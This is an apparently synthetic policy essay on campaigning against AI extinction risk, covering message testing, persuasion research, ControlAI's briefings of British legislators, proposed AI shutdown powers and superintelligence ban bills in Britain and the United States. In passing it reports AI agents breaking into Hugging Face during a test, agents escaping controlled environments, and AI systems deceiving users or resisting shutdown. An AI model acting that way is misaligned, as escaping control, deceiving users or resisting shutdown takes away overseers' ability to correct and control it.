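Extinction came last in two tests by different organisations in different countries, which is reasonable evidence against opening with it for a general audience. The tests are less useful for choosing an alternative. Jobs ranked first in America but far below the environment in Britain, and the American test included neither the environment nor fraud.

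The best message may also vary with the audience. In the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, Trippenbach and colleagues identified two groups that were unusually worried about AI and unusually active in politics. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, feel more secure in their jobs, and worry about future generations and AI in warfare. World Guardians seem more receptive to warnings about catastrophe, but the researchers sorted people by general attitudes and did not test the 18 messages on either group.

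### The case for talking about extinction plainly

The first argument for speaking plainly is honesty. A campaigner who thinks AI may kill everyone but talks only about jobs is hiding the main reason for the campaign. Listeners who find out may stop trusting the rest of the argument, and opponents have a strong incentive to point it out.

Consistent messaging also matters. If experts warn a legislator about extinction while constituents write only about chatbots, the legislator can reasonably conclude that voters want rules for chatbots. People may also infer that campaigners who rarely mention extinction don't really believe it could happen. Soares made a similar complaint about the insiders' letter.

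The most practical objection is that concern about nearer harms may produce laws that don't address the larger one. A minimum age for chatbot users would do nothing about a system that a company uses internally to design its successor. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this, warning that parental controls or content warnings could calm the public without giving regulators any new capacity to deal with catastrophic risks.

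They hope instead that anger over suicides linked to chatbots will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would apply to many dangers at once. They compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy, though they don't claim AI will follow the same course. Even a good testing law could come too late if it applied only at release, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test.

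A Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence (2025) offers some support for this worry. It argued that fights over particular AI harms, such as wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, had stayed local and had not joined into a movement about AI's larger risks. Much has happened since, but a protest against one use of AI doesn't automatically become a campaign about superintelligence.

These arguments concern what campaigners owe their listeners and which laws would follow, and they do not depend on extinction being a persuasive opening. Someone could accept every result from the message tests and still insist on mentioning extinction early in the conversation.

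ControlAI campaigns on extinction risk. Its *Talking to friends and the public* advises supporters to start from whatever the listener already cares about, then move from what AI can do today to near-term problems and finally to the long-term danger. It suggests comparisons with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where engineers have to show that a design is safe before people rely on it. The advice is sensible, but ControlAI gives no measurements of how well it works.

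FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends moving away from stories of inevitable harm and explaining how people can design AI differently. This advice applies to messages about both jobs and extinction, because a listener who concludes that nothing can be done has little reason to act.

### Whether extinction warnings distract from other harms

Critics concerned with discrimination, misinformation and working conditions have long said that talk of extinction distracts from the people AI is already harming. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* gives the total sample as 10,800.

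Participants in the experiments saw AI's risks presented in different ways and then said what worried them. Warnings about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but did not reduce their concern about present harms, which DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, said remained high. Participants ranked present threats such as bias, misinformation and job losses above existential ones. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that the public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

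This is good evidence that an individual can worry about both kinds of harm. It doesn't settle whether the two compete for attention in a newspaper or a parliament, where space and time are limited. It also doesn't contradict the message tests, since a warning can raise concern about extinction and still be a poor way to get people to act.

Campaigners have already tried working together. PauseAI, which warns about extinction, and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, were among the groups behind a London march in February 2026. *One year of PauseAI UK* says the two groups come from traditionally opposed camps and had equal numbers at the march.

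### Authors, experts and chatbots as messengers

A message may also work better from some people than from others, though few studies of AI risk have measured this. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which had famous signatories, coincided with a peak in searches for "AI extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues found that the Bletchley Park summit, an international meeting on AI safety later that year, had little effect on those searches. In their message test, appeals to consensus did worse than direct descriptions of risk when the subject was jobs or children. Campaigners therefore have some reason to doubt that a list of eminent supporters will persuade people who aren't already interested.

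There are better measurements for one author speaking in person. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after the event.

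Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the researchers averaged the midpoints. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up, and 6 moved down. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

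People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing about the subject before. The result for experts comes from two people changing their answers, so it could easily be chance. The change among newcomers is harder to dismiss, but that group was very small.

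The study had no control group, such as an audience that answered the same questions before and after a talk on another subject, so it can't show how much answers change just because people see a question twice. People who have just listened to an author for an hour may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if those who disliked the talk were more likely to leave early, the average would overstate its effect.

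The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers gave when asked a similar question in 2023. People who choose to attend a book event on extinction are already interested, which a campaigner can't assume of people reached through an advertisement. Soares and Kestin also took part in the event they were evaluating.

AI systems can be effective at persuading people. In two pre-registered experiments with 14,779 people, researchers had conversational AI models try to persuade participants on a range of subjects. The models raised the share who signed real petitions by 19.7 percentage points. A campaign against dangerous AI might hesitate to use AI this way, and the result is only weak evidence about leaflets or videos, which can't answer objections.

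### What informed discussion changes

Deliberative exercises give a group of ordinary citizens balanced information and time to discuss it, then ask for their views or recommendations. They differ from persuasion because the organisers aren't supposed to favour a particular answer.

The clearest measurements come from Britain, where the innovation charity Nesta organised a deliberation on a government AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Social Readiness* reports that participants' comfort with AI in public services rose by 12%. Trust in the public sector to use it responsibly rose by 11%, and belief that such use would benefit society rose by 16%. Participants also recommended safeguards, including strong protection against manipulation of the model, and the developers accepted all their recommendations.

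At Harvard, discussion made people more worried about AI, and in the Nesta exercise it made them more comfortable. The topic discussed probably explains most of the difference, since software that sorts consultation responses is very different from superintelligence. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of opinion research, found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it but can also be more concerned about certain risks. Campaigners therefore can't assume that a better-informed public would be more frightened.

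After discussing AI, the People's Panel on AI, a group of British citizens, recommended a global governing body that would bring together citizens, impartial experts and governments, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI*. The panel also asked for training for workers and public education on both risks and opportunities. These proposals show what one group wanted after discussion, but not whether the discussion changed their minds.

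Some campaigners want such panels to bind governments. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) reports that the coalition behind the London march asked for binding citizens' assemblies on AI and, separately, for a global pause on frontier research. These demands could conflict, because an assembly might reject a pause after hearing the evidence. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* describes a less drastic arrangement that would connect local deliberation with international meetings on AI.

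### From a changed answer to lasting belief and action

A person who changes their answer after an hour-long talk may return to the old one a month later. The Harvard study did not follow up with its audience after the event, so it can't show whether the change lasted.

Research on other subjects suggests that how long persuasion lasts depends on how it happens. Alan Gerber and colleagues randomised the timing of television advertisements in the 2006 race for governor of Texas and found strong effects on voters' preferences that faded quickly. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later found that a doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The effects of a long discussion of AI may therefore last longer than those of a short video. But most people have never thought much about AI, so their beliefs about it could also be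 easier to dislodge than long-held attitudes.

A lasting belief doesn't always lead to action either. In the experiments with conversational AI, the researchers found no evidence that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour were correlated. This is a serious problem for message testing, because the message that most improves survey answers may not be the one that gets people to sign a petition. A campaign that wants signatures, phone calls or donations would do better to measure those directly.

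Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on work and substantial demand for government intervention. Despite this concern, AI had not become a strongly polarising political issue in advanced democracies. The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest a possible reason. Participants cared deeply about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. A campaign that leads with jobs would have to convince such people that government should solve the problem.

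## How legislators respond to voters and campaigners

Pressure on legislators is the third stage between public belief and an international agreement. Political scientists have studied it for decades, mostly in the United States and mostly on taxes, spending and social policy. They have found that legislators respond to voters, but less when few voters care strongly, and that legislators often misjudge what their voters want. The fullest record of this stage for AI comes from Britain, where one small organisation has been briefing members of Parliament since late 2024.

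### Whether public opinion changes policy

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known pessimistic result in 2014. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed changes to American federal policy, and checked whether the government had made each change within four years. They then estimated the separate influence of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens (at the 90th percentile of income) and organised interest groups. Going from the lowest to the highest level of support among the affluent raised the predicted chance of a change by 76 percentage points. The figure was 56 points for interest groups and 3 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, for middle-income citizens.

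Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, so their influence is hard to separate. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data in 2017 and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Gilens and Page could still answer that a group has no influence of its own if it gets what it wants only because richer people want it too.

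Another of their findings, less disputed and more important for AI, is that American government is slow to change anything. Even proposals that 80% of the public supported became policy only about 43% of the time. Majorities of 60 or 70% for slower or more careful AI development therefore don't by themselves make a law likely, particularly when its opponents are among the richest companies in the world.

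Winning a law can also reduce public demand for more. In Wlezien's thermostatic model, published in 1995, the public asks for more of a policy when it has too little and for less when it has too much. The model is *R* = *P\** − *P*, where *P\** is the level of policy people want, *P* is the level they have, and *R* is the demand that pollsters measure by asking whether government should do more. Suppose the public wants AI regulation of strictness 7 on a ten-point scale and has 2, so demand is 5. If a moderate law raises strictness to 5, demand falls to 2, even though the public still wants 7. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending.

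A law on testing or reporting could therefore weaken a campaign for a prohibition by satisfying many of the voters it relies on. The AI Policy Institute's poll suggested this, since support for a ban collapsed when respondents could choose safety standards instead. The model also implies that demand for regulation will grow if a government refuses to regulate, and that a frightening incident, by raising *P\**, can increase demand even after a law has passed. But where people pay little attention to what the government does, their demands don't adjust much in either direction.

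Paul Burstein's 2003 review of 30 studies is more encouraging. It found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases researchers had tested, and that the effect was large enough to matter in at least a third. The effect was stronger on issues the public considered important. This puts AI campaigners at a disadvantage, because few voters rank AI among their top issues, and legislators who ignore the majority on it can expect few of their voters to punish them.

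### What legislators know about their voters

Legislators can't follow opinion they don't know about. In 2016, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes asked about a hundred senior congressional staff to estimate support in their own district or state for five policies, including background checks on gun sales and limits on carbon emissions. Their study, published in 2019, compared the answers with estimates from large opinion surveys. The staff were often far off, and 92% underestimated support for background checks. Those who had more contact with business groups than with mass-membership groups tended to make larger errors. The sample was small and voluntary, but staff who knew less about their constituents' views are unlikely to have been more willing to take part.

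Correcting such errors can change votes. For an experiment published in 2011, Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed more than 10,000 people in New Mexico about a budget proposal that the state legislature was about to consider. They gave a randomly chosen half of the 70 members of the state's House of Representatives the results for their own districts. Those members were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. When Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later offered American officials similar information, few looked at it, and the offer did not make officials' perceptions more accurate. The New Mexico result may have depended on timing, since members there received survey results about a vote they were about to cast.

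Constituents can also deliver the information themselves. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) randomised which of Michigan's 148 state legislators would receive phone calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan found that emails increased legislators' support for a smoke-free workplace bill.

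Both experiments show that contact from ordinary people can cause a legislator to vote differently, which surveys and case histories can't easily show. But state legislators rarely face heavy lobbying over an anti-bullying bill, and they receive much less mail than a member of Congress or a British MP. A vote to restrict the AI industry would be politically harder, so the 12 points are better read as a sign that contact can work than as a forecast of its effect on AI bills.

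Constituents' views on AI are also hard to summarize for a legislator. The AI Policy Institute's poll found that voters prefer a temporary ban to no regulation, but prefer safety standards to a ban. A campaigner could accurately report the first finding, and an industry lobbyist the second.

### ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament

ControlAI relies mainly on direct briefings, meetings in which campaigners explain an issue to a legislator or their staff and ask for a specific act. In an evaluation of the British campaign, lgonza and a co-author describe a sequence of outreach, briefing, signature, public statement and parliamentary action. About three staff members worked on the campaign. They started with no contacts in Parliament, so they wrote to members to ask for meetings.

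*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is an account by García Martínez, who leads the campaign. By February 2026 she had delivered 140 introductory briefings, all but 14 of them to legislators in person. About 42% were with members of the House of Commons, 35% with members of the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Many legislators were surprised to hear that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer has programmed it to do so. One interrupted her halfway through to ask what they could do about it, and since then she has told legislators earlier in the conversation what they can do.

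ControlAI ended its briefings by asking legislators to sign a three-paragraph statement. It notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It then says that specialised AI brings benefits but superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. Staff and MPs who saw an early version predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the other legislatures.

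This result needs explaining because the message tests on the public had found extinction to be the weakest theme. A legislator in a meeting can ask questions for half an hour, while the people in those tests read only a sentence or two. The statement is also easier to sign than it first appears. It attributes the warning about extinction to other people, calls on the government to keep a promise on regulation that it had already made, and does not call for a ban. lgonza rates it as a high-commitment request, which is fair for the sentence on superintelligence but too high for the rest.

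According to García Martínez, the first ten supporters were the hardest to find, because signing was riskier when no colleague had done it. The number of supporters then rose steadily with each round of briefings, to 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced the campaigners to colleagues, and some legislators whom ControlAI had never approached got involved. She also credits the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress, both of which were outside the campaign's control.

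The evaluators date the start of the campaign to December 2024 and so count sixteen months. García Martínez says she began briefings in September 2024 and was doing them systematically from November. Counting from September lowers the average from nearly eight signatures a month to about six.

Some supporters later spoke publicly. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, called for a moratorium on superintelligence in his February 2026 article *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Members of the House of Lords raised the subject in two debates, one of which was about an international moratorium.

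The campaign's first attempt to change the law was NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted it with the organisation's help and tabled it on 18 March 2026. It would have let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. Ministers would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment. The government did not endorse it, and the Commons had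 not considered it when the evaluation appeared in May.

### What an email achieves and what a meeting achieves

ControlAI reports that about 48.5% of the legislators it met who had not already supported the campaign signed afterwards, or roughly one signature for every two meetings. Its British subscribers sent legislators more than 10,000 emails, which the evaluators credit with 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails.

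A meeting takes much more work than an email, so comparing them one for one on these figures misleadingly makes a meeting look hundreds of times more effective. Three people working for sixteen months amount to 48 months of staff time, or about eight working days for each of the 125 signatures. If a constituent spends five minutes on an email, 1,000 to 2,000 emails take between 10 and 21 eight-hour days, which no organisation has to pay for. On this estimate, emails take between 1.3 and 2.6 times as much work per signature as meetings.

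The two success rates also have different denominators. ControlAI's rate for meetings covers only legislators who agreed to meet and had not yet signed, so it leaves out those who ignored the invitation. The 10,000 emails include messages to legislators who never replied and presumably to some who had already signed.

Emails may also have helped to produce signatures that the evaluators credit to briefings. García Martínez says that growing numbers of constituents writing to their MPs made the issue more salient and MPs easier to engage. An MP who has received thirty emails about superintelligence has a reason to accept a briefing on it, and if that MP then signs, the evaluators would credit the briefing. Emails can't explain most of the recruitment, because they became common only in the second half of 2025.

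Meetings don't account for all the other signatures either. If all of the roughly 160 meetings had been with legislators who hadn't signed, a success rate of 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures, leaving 47 from other routes. Some legislators signed by email or before a meeting had properly begun, perhaps because a colleague had already persuaded them. Recruitment through colleagues is probably an important part of the campaign, and neither rate measures it.

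ControlAI could measure the effect of emails directly by copying the Michigan experiment. It would randomly choose which MPs' constituents to ask for emails first, then compare how many MPs in each group agreed to meet and how many signed. It has enough supporters to do this. Its founder, writing as Andrea (2026), reports that more than 30,000 people in the United States and Britain had sent over 160,000 messages to their legislators through its tools.

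### Comparing it with earlier campaigns

The evaluation concludes that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest in recent British politics. Its two authors disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI could comment on a draft before publication. Much of the data came from ControlAI, and the authors chose the eight comparison campaigns themselves and end by recommending that donors give ControlAI more money. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and public signatures are easy to check, but the choice of what to count deserves attention.

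The total of 125 includes peers and members of devolved legislatures, while some of the other campaigns counted only MPs. The 93 Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The table compares only MPs, using the evaluators' figures for four of the campaigns.

| Campaign | MPs | Months | MPs per month | Parliamentary staff | What MPs supported |
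|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (from 2024) | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 | Statement on superintelligence and regulation |
| Zero Hour (from 2020) | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | 1–2 | Climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge (from 2011) | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 | 3–5 | Referendum on EU membership |
| The Big Ask (from 2005) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10–20 | Motion for a climate law |

Counted this way, ControlAI recruited MPs at the same pace as Zero Hour, a climate campaign with fewer parliamentary staff, and more slowly than the other two. The evaluators would have a strong reply: climate change and the European Union were familiar subjects with large followings, whereas almost no legislator had taken a position on extinction from AI before 2024. ControlAI's record is impressive for a new issue, but the MP figures don't show that it was the fastest.

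Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign is the most useful comparison because it ended in a law. The environmental group launched it in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke, built a coalition of more than 100 organisations, and persuaded around 200,000 people to write to their MPs. In total, 412 MPs signed an early day motion (a formal proposal that Parliament rarely debates) calling for a climate law with binding targets. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and it became law in November 2008.

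Signing such a motion commits an MP to very little, arguably less than signing ControlAI's statement. But nearly two-thirds of MPs signed the Big Ask's motion, and voters in almost every constituency wrote to their MPs. The Conservative opposition under David Cameron had also taken up the idea, so the Labour government risked looking weaker than its rivals on the environment. The government could meet the demand with its own bill. ControlAI has supporters in several parties, but no major British party has yet competed with the government in this way on superintelligence.

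### From signatures to legislation

Sobel went further on 8 September 2026, when he introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. This avoids measuring whether a machine is cleverer than people, but somebody would still have to judge whether a system had this ability before anyone had seen it used. The bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to such a system.

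Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. These legislators were evidently willing to go beyond regulation and ask for a ban, but they were fewer than the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May.

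The UK government said the bill was not the right approach. Its opposition matters because ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable. Bills from individual members seldom become law, and their sponsors often use them to attract attention and put pressure on ministers. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further than its second reading (the first full debate on a bill), scheduled for 13 November.

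In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power by tabling his own amendment to the cyber security bill. Ministers rejected it on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). This objection is serious because the leading AI companies do most of their work in the United States. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, had defended NC12 on narrower grounds, saying that it would help if attackers misused British data centres or someone was building superintelligence on British soil. A domestic switch could deal with those cases, but not with a dangerous system running abroad.

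The government then added an AI clause of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* dates the amendment to 19 October and says it was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) said the clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. But in *Cyber security*, Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, considered the clause too narrow because it lets the government gather information after an incident involving "loss of oversight or control" and leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one.

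The bill that Sobel had tried to amend came to include a government clause on loss of control over AI, but that clause concerned information, while his had concerned shutdown. Campaigners can reasonably treat the clause as progress, though on Wlezien's model a partial measure like this could reduce demand for further measures.

By November, other parliamentarians were asking for more. The Commons committee that covers business and science recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill for the next session, along with a new regulator that could pause high-risk training and block model releases. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee found ten gaps in existing safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to access models or halt unsafe development. The committee's proposal resembles binding safety standards more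 than a prohibition, but a regulator with those powers could in practice stop work on superintelligence.

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists his promises, including a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair and an attempt to agree international safeguards during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted humans to keep control of AI systems, developers to disclose risks, and independent experts to check their work, but he did not propose a ban.

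### What moved the British government

ControlAI had briefed the Prime Minister's office before May 2026, and Burnham's language in November was close to what its supporters had been saying for a year. The campaign may have influenced him, but the government had rejected both the bill and the shutdown power in September, when the campaign was already well established, and other things had changed by the end of November.

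A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had forced it to take services offline, and Burnham said the attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that he told MPs the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. On 29 November the AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned him in a letter that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham attributed his concern to the institute and to conversations with the heads of AI companies. He didn't mention ControlAI, which proves little because prime ministers rarely credit lobbyists with changing their minds, but the timing of his concern fits the attack and the letter better than the campaign.

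The signatures are easier to attribute to the campaign. ControlAI had collected 125 by May, two months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the summer's incidents can't explain them. By then the campaign had built a group of legislators who understood the issue and an organisation ready to draft a bill for them. When the incidents made AI urgent, Sobel could introduce a prohibition within weeks. This kind of preparation is probably the most useful thing a small campaign can do in years when its issue gets little attention, although nobody can show how much less would have happened without it.

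ControlAI also had far less access to ministers than the industry did. Government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other supporters of the industry, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for technology, lgonza counts nearly nine industry voices for every non-industry one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups combined had 28.

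The evaluators acknowledge that these figures aren't directly comparable, because ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament while companies concentrated on ministers. Ministers also have good reasons to meet an industry that they want to attract and may have to regulate. Even so, the difference helps explain the campaign's results. It did best with the MPs and peers it met most, who could sign, speak and table amendments, and much less well with the ministers who decided whether those amendments would pass.

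### The United States Congress

ControlAI's American campaign is smaller relative to its target. With the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, it briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, roughly one in six, over about nine months. García Martínez cites a count of 299 federal lobbyists who worked for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI in 2024, though the first three companies lobby on many subjects besides AI. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI shared a draft bill banning superintelligence with offices of both parties.

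On 16 September 2026, the larger American coalition, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations, wrote to Senate leaders with different requests (ARI 2026). They said the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts showed that advanced AI poses "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked that government set mandatory safety standards, that independent experts evaluate advanced models, and that Congress leave states free to pass stricter laws.

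Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside AI safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The coalition could be that broad partly because it did not ask for a ban or a pause. Its main demand also matches the option voters preferred when the AI Policy Institute made them choose. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, signed too, presumably because it regards standards as better than nothing or a first step.

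In September, a bipartisan group of ten House members wrote to their leaders asking them to speed up pending AI oversight bills. They cited the agents that had escaped controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The group was only about 2% of the House and did not ask for new legislation, but its letter is evidence that the incidents worried members of both parties.

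Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day. Besides the pause and the permanent ban, the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to write safety rules and enforce the ban. A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. Like Sobel's bill, the act came soon after the summer's break-ins, and Sanders's office said the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made the law necessary (MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026)).

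House and Senate leaders sent the two versions to committees, where most American bills fail. Neither had become law by early November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and on 2 December Sanders was still asking the Senate to act. President Trump's administration had ruled out mandatory licensing of new models and set up a voluntary process in which companies share models with the government before release.

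The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be more favourable to a strong AI law, because Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* why such a law would still be hard to pass. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority block a vote. If every Democrat voted in favour, the bill would need 4 Republicans. Wiblin thinks that is achievable, but Trump could veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so the bill would then need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

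Wiblin therefore expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as making companies protect their models from theft by China and tightening export controls on chips. Less certain examples are protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report incidents to Congress and creating emergency shutdown powers. None of these measures would stop a company from building superintelligence, although incident reports and whistleblowers would make it harder to do so in secret. Wiblin also suggests attaching AI provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. A president who would veto a separate AI bill may find it harder to veto a bill he needs that includes the same provisions. In March, Sobel similarly tried to add a shutdown power to a cyber security bill that the government already wanted.

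## What business owners can do

Business groups lobby on most AI bills, and so far they have mainly warned about the cost of regulation. An owner who worries about existential risk could argue for regulation instead. Owners can write letters and vote like anyone else, but they also employ local people, belong to trade associations, buy software, sign contracts, take out insurance, and speak to staff and customers every day. Most of these activities don't put them in contact with anyone who makes decisions about frontier AI.

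### Access to legislators

Congressional staff seek out business opinion. *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, by Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, draws on interviews with 18 senior staff and the 2016 survey of about a hundred staff discussed in the previous section. Most issues bring in little or no mail, so staff contact "stakeholders", meaning anyone who stands to gain or lose from a policy, including business owners. District staff also attend Rotary clubs and local chambers of commerce and report what they hear, and members of Congress visit firms on trips home. Owners can meet staff and members on these occasions without hiring a lobbyist.

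Staff may also give letters from businesses extra weight. The survey asked them to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill, and randomly varied who had written them. On a four-point scale of how well the letters represented local opinion, those from employees of a large local company scored 2.62, those from people identified only as constituents scored 2.23, and those from members of a citizens' group scored 1.94. But staff were hardly more likely to mention the company letters to their boss than the constituents' letters. The experiment didn't include small firms or letters from owners.

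In theory, a small-business owner's support for regulation could carry weight. In a 1985 model, the political scientist Randall Calvert showed that advice from a source with a known bias can be most useful when it goes against that bias. Staff expect businesses to oppose regulation, so they may learn more from an owner who uses AI every day and still wants binding rules for its developers.

The Congressional Management Foundation, which advises congressional offices, writes in the Star Tribune's *'Special interests' in Washington are closer to home than you might think* that constituents connected to a local business, trade association or non-profit influence lawmakers most. Staff have consistently told the foundation that in-person meetings are among the best ways to influence an undecided member. LegBranch's *Staff perspectives on the state of constituent correspondence in the U.S. Congress*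 concludes that calls, emails and letters rarely influence policy. These findings are compatible if offices merely log most written messages but listen to visitors.

An owner's influence on legislators is still limited. An American owner has one representative and two senators, and a British owner has one MP. Any of these legislators can sign a statement or sponsor a bill, but none can pass a law alone, and one who has already adopted their party's position on AI is unlikely to abandon it for one firm.

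### Whether political donations buy access

Some owners also give to political campaigns. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested whether donating gets people better meetings. In the summer of 2013, a liberal campaign group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with about a dozen of its local members, all of them political donors, to discuss a bill banning a chemical. In its emails, the group told a randomly chosen third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest that they were concerned constituents.

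The member of Congress or chief of staff agreed to meet 12.5% of the groups described as donors (about 8 of 64) and 2.4% of those described as constituents (about 3 of 127). With so few meetings, the size of the effect is uncertain, but Kalla and Broockman calculated that chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Donor groups didn't get more meetings overall. About 52% of them met somebody from the office, compared with about 57% of the constituent groups.

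The experiment doesn't show that better access changed policy. Legislators in the two groups cosponsored the bill at equal rates during the study, but only nine did so in total, too few to reveal an effect. The experiment was also limited to visitors from a campaign group and offices of one party.

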